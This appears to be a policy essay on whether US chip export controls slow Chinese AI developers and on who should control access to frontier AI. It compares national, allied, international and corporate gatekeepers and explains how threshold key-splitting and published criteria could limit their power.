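R1 does not show that a skilled team can build a strong model without good American chips. It was built on an earlier model, V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 does show that such a team needs few of these chips. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H100s could supply in five months.

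Those who think the controls have failed can point to a steady run of successors. Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026 only 95 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Huang says China already has enough computing power to build frontier models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, makes the different criticism that chip controls target training, while China also gains from using open models in its factories and collecting the data they generate. Controls could therefore slow Chinese training without affecting that advantage.

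On the other reading, the controls do slow Chinese developers down. American laboratories have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, did together. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and noted that its preliminary score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He attributed many of its gains to its size. Chinese developers therefore seem to be making steady progress while still limited by a shortage of compute.

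The Institute for Progress has tried to measure how far having less compute sets developers back. According to Heffernan's summary in *United States vs China* (2026), a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about six and a half, and distillation accounts for the difference. A 13-month lead from that advantage implies that the effective compute behind frontier models grows about thirteenfold a year. The efficiency estimates are uncertain enough that it could be growing thirtyfold. In that case, the same advantage would give a lead of only about ten months, and distillation would have closed a third of it instead of half.

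Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict. Its upper figure is also far above the 13 months that the Institute for Progress estimates compute alone would give.

A shortage of chips probably hurts most when a company has to serve many users. A laboratory with half the chips it wants can train for twice as long, but a chatbot's users need answers right away. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that running models in China used the equivalent of 237,000 H100s around the clock, while large training runs needed a cluster of about 128,000 that was in use only part of the time. Moonshot's pause on new subscribers after the launch of Kimi K3 fits this pattern.

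A lack of money could also explain some of the compute shortage. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April that export controls and limited capital had both left Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, short of compute. Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong offers a test. If it raises a large sum and still has to turn customers away, it is short of chips, but if the queues disappear, it mainly lacked cash. Buyers already pay well above list price for smuggled chips, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem.

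The November rule offers another test of whether rented chips abroad have kept Chinese developers close to the American frontier. If they have, the lag should grow during 2027 as developers lose access to those chips, after some months of releasing models already in training. But American companies are also tightening their defences against distillation, so a growing lag would not show which measure had worked. It would help to know how much compute each new Chinese model used and which chips supplied it. The strongest evidence that the controls had failed would be a model that matched the American frontier and was trained from the start on Chinese chips, without a stronger model's answers.

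The popularity of Chinese models doesn't show that China has the chips to run them. Mozilla counted seven open-weight models built in China among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. But any company can host an open-weight model, including American companies with as many Nvidia chips as they can afford, so those figures show only that the Chinese models are good and cheap. Prices, usage limits and waiting times on the Chinese developers' own services would be better evidence of whether China has enough chips.

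For now, the evidence fits a delay of about half a year better than a failure. Whether that is long enough depends on how the US government wants to use the time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow its own development, and getting no clear answer.

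## Who should control the access points?

The United States government has the final say over most access points to frontier AI. It can act faster than any other candidate, but shutting out friendly countries gives them a reason to build or buy substitutes. For chips, a group of allies is the most workable alternative to US control, because its members own most of the supply chain. An international agency would give other countries more of a say but take years to set up. Companies are best placed to judge individual users, but they have no democratic mandate to do so.

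| Holder | What it could enforce | Whom it answers to | How it could abuse its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Licences for chips and models, with criminal penalties | Its own voters, legislature and courts | Pressing allies on unrelated matters; favouring some companies |
| A group of allies | Matching licences at every stage of the supply chain | Several governments, each with its own voters | Protecting members' industries; keeping poorer countries out |
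| An international body | Inspections, and certificates that suppliers require before shipping chips | Its member states | Leaking what inspectors learn; going easy on powerful members |
| Companies | Accounts, refusals and release dates for their own models | Shareholders, customers and the courts | Shutting out competitors; overriding elected governments |

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a country can use the central points, or hubs, of an economic network against those who depend on it. Networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers join where most others already are. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe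 every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A state needs suitable laws and agencies to use a hub for monitoring other countries or cutting them off. The United States could monitor much of the world's internet traffic, but it had no legal means of ordering its internet companies to cut other countries off. In finance, the United States and its European allies could do both when they agreed, through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers.

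Cloud companies' customer records and chips that report their location can show a government who is using AI chips and where, and export licences let it deny access. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models suggests that export law may give the US government a power over AI models that it lacked over the internet, though no court has ruled on this.

Farrell and Newman expect countries that fear exclusion to isolate themselves, develop their own chokepoints or build other networks. Countries stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018. Losing allies would be a greater danger to American power, because they control important hubs themselves, such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, or could build credible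 alternatives.

In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter in October 2026, Farrell argues that when every power acquires chokepoints, each one's attempt to protect itself alarms the others and leaves all of them less secure. China's system for restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need, closely resembles the American export controls that prompted it.

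### How allies responded to the June cut-off

The first reactions fit the theory. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that governments abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch", although the incident had also drawn attention to the models' capabilities. Around the same time, a group of British companies, including the defence firm BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

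However, the number of national AI programmes had been rising for years. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by the end of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. The cut-off came on 12 June, so it can explain very few of these projects. In February, CNAS (2026) had already found many countries hedging in case Washington restricted access. The cut-off therefore strengthened an existing trend, and the count for the second half of the year will be a better measure of its effect.

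Most of these projects still depend on American technology. In the same think tank's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (CNAS, 2026), more than three fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April. UDN's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* cites research showing that developers trained 92 per cent of national language models at least partly on Nvidia chips.

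More than half of the national models are adaptations of foreign ones, most often Meta's Llama and then Alibaba's Qwen, according to Financiarul's *56% dintre modelele AI suverane pornesc de la tehnologii străine*. A country that has downloaded Llama cannot lose it to an export order, but it depends on Meta or someone else to publish a better model. Switching to Chinese models does not remove this dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives models away to sell the technology around them, and UDN cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials are considering limits on foreign use of their best models.

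Allies have also kept cooperating with Washington. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, while the June restrictions were still in force. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). So far, allies are hedging against dependence on the United States more than breaking with it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that American leverage will last only while the capability gap stays large and allies find the terms of access credible.

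### One government or several?

A single government can stop a shipment or a service within hours without persuading anyone else. But the people it affects abroad cannot vote it out, and they may not know the rules. Under a June executive order, American officials can ask to see certain models before anyone else does. RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

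The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain, a US ally, had no formal way to challenge the decision its safety testing depended on.

If several governments had to approve a decision, none of them could cut off the others alone. For example, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree that chip sales to a member need no licence unless most of them vote to require one. Their decisions would be more predictable but slower. European countries had authority over SWIFT, for instance, but the European Union could use it only when all its members agreed on sanctions.

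Nothing like this exists yet. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 promises trusted supply chains and sets up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Its ten signatories included Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan, and the Netherlands was due to sign a week later. Meanwhile Congress has been working on the MATCH Act, through which the US alone would make rules for its allies' companies. The act aims to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China their less advanced lithography machines.

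A more ambitious plan would have allies develop frontier models together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an American-led partnership of governments and companies that would start with a pilot and gradually absorb other frontier projects into highly secure sites. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the largest training runs to a few companies or a single state. But if the partnership absorbed its rivals, nobody outside it could easily check its work or offer customers an alternative.

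### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield's second proposal is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would work in three steps:

1. A country adopts its own rules for frontier AI. Developers must announce large training runs in advance, protect the weights and share safety test results, and data centres must report how their chips are used.
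2. The agency checks that the rules meet a common standard and that the country enforces them, eventually by inspecting data centres.
3. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, supplier countries export advanced chips only to countries that pass.

Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record it in a register. Later they would add random audits and, eventually, controls on the chips themselves. A country that expelled the inspectors would keep its existing chips but could not buy new ones, so the penalty would grow as those chips became outdated.

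The agency could certify countries, but only the exporting states could withhold chips. If the United States supplied an uncertified but friendly country, the agency could do little more than object. The IAEA has a similar weakness. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international system that could halt all training above a set limit. They cite proposals to apply extra scrutiny to any cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second (about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed) and to any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Several companies have already completed runs that a hard limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have forbidden.

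### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict, but only one to three companies at many stages of the AI supply chain.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker for what inspectors would measure. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year. Inspectors can also tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment, but the same AI chips can run a translation service or help plan a cyberattack. Finally, accounting for every chip in a building would not show whether someone had copied the model weights.

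Time is another difference. Belfield says the nuclear system took decades to build and expects his own institutions to take years or decades. His plan also assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge, concentrated clusters. He accepts that large improvements in efficiency or in training across many sites would weaken the case for his plan.

The offer of chips may not persuade China, whose participation matters most, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips they could legally import. The United States also has a stronger commercial reason to share AI than it had to share nuclear weapons. Anthropic says 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to the Straits Times column *AI has granted America vast new powers*.

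The same column describes a part of nuclear history that does apply to frontier AI. After the Second World War, the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme. Britain developed its own technology, as Farrell and Newman would expect of an excluded ally, after which cooperation resumed in the 1950s.

### Any three of five

The developer could encrypt the model weights and divide the key among several parties so that no single party could release the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key this way in 1979.

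Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a curve that passes through 7 when *x* is zero, such as:

*y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>

Each holder receives one point on the curve. The values of *y* for *x* = 1 to 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Many such curves pass through any two points, so two holders cannot recover the key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

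Suppose the five holders are the American, British and Japanese governments, an international agency and the developer. An American president who wanted to give the model to a favoured company would need two of the others to agree. A thief who bribed one official would get nothing useful. But any three holders could block a release, even if the other two needed the model to defend against a cyberattack.

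The number of shares required determines which of these risks is greater. The table assumes that each share has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, that each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Who can block a release | Chance in a year that thieves get enough shares | Chance that too few holders are reachable when everyone wants a release |
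|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Only all five together | 23% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | Any three | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | Any one | 0.00003% | 41% |

It is doubtful that the holders would be independent of one another. If Britain and Japan relied on the United States for chips, the United States might in practice control three shares. The holders would need to include parties independent enough to refuse its demands.

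A split key also protects only the encrypted copy. The developer has the unencrypted weights during training and could keep a copy. Once three holders release the model to someone who can copy it, they cannot lock it again. Lasting limits would require chips that run the model only with the holders' approval, and such chips exist only as designs.

Stopping a model that is already running needs a different rule, since waiting for three signatures could let an attack continue. The rule might let any one holder pause the model for a few days but require three to extend the pause. That would still let a single government interrupt the service.

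### Companies as gatekeepers

Companies can respond to a new kind of misuse the same day, but only on their own services. They can also restrain a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says the Pentagon accepted the company's limits in 2025, when it put Claude on classified networks, and in early 2026 asked the company to drop them.

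People who fear government surveillance may welcome Anthropic's refusal, but it also meant a private company was limiting what an elected government could do. RUSI argues that without shared standards for access, each company has to negotiate alone and is easier to pressure. Companies also have a commercial reason to give in, because being a trusted government partner can help them win contracts. In *Algorithmic war*, Douthat sees one path leading to nationalisation in all but name and another to a corporate takeover of government.

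### The concentration of power and its safeguards

Whoever controls the access points, controlled access gives a few people a great deal of power. If the best models make companies more productive, those people influence which companies and countries grow rich. If the models are also the best at finding software flaws, a government that keeps them for itself gains an advantage in breaking into everyone else's computers. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, estimates that within five to ten years the European Union could spend about €1 trillion a year on AI, most of it going to American cloud companies. Mistral sells a European alternative, so he has an incentive to estimate high.

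RUSI worries more about how decisions are made. When officials treat access as a matter of national security, they move decisions about it from public debate to a small group that does not have to explain them.

Abolishing the controls would not spread this power evenly, since five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. It is more practical to limit what a gatekeeper can do, and there are four main proposals for doing so.

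The first is to set the threshold so that it covers few developers. Belfield points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold would not affect anyone else. But the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it then covers more developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise it quickly, as the European Commission can without a full parliamentary vote. Officials who can do that can also widen their own powers. If each change had an expiry date, they would have to justify it again to keep it.

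**Published criteria** let people see whether a gatekeeper treats similar cases alike. The EU's AI Act sets out when its AI Office may demand documents or evaluate a model, whereas the American threshold is secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the uncertainty around the American "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to new models. Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass, but that reason does not apply to eligibility rules or decision deadlines.

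An appeal is of little use unless it is quick, because an order like the one in June can end before a court rules on it. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking for transparent and fair enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, but the government had no duty to answer it. A useful appeal body would be independent of the department that issued the order, decide within days and hear foreign customers too.

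Independent auditors could check both the models and the gatekeeper, for example by comparing the applications the gatekeeper accepted with those it refused. RUSI finds no agreement on how much access auditors would need. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office, because it is their regulator.

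These safeguards would probably do more to build allies' trust if they were in place before the next cut-off. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Obama administration declassified documents, appointed outside reviewers and added protections for foreigners. Europe's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and it is now considering a challenge to a third.
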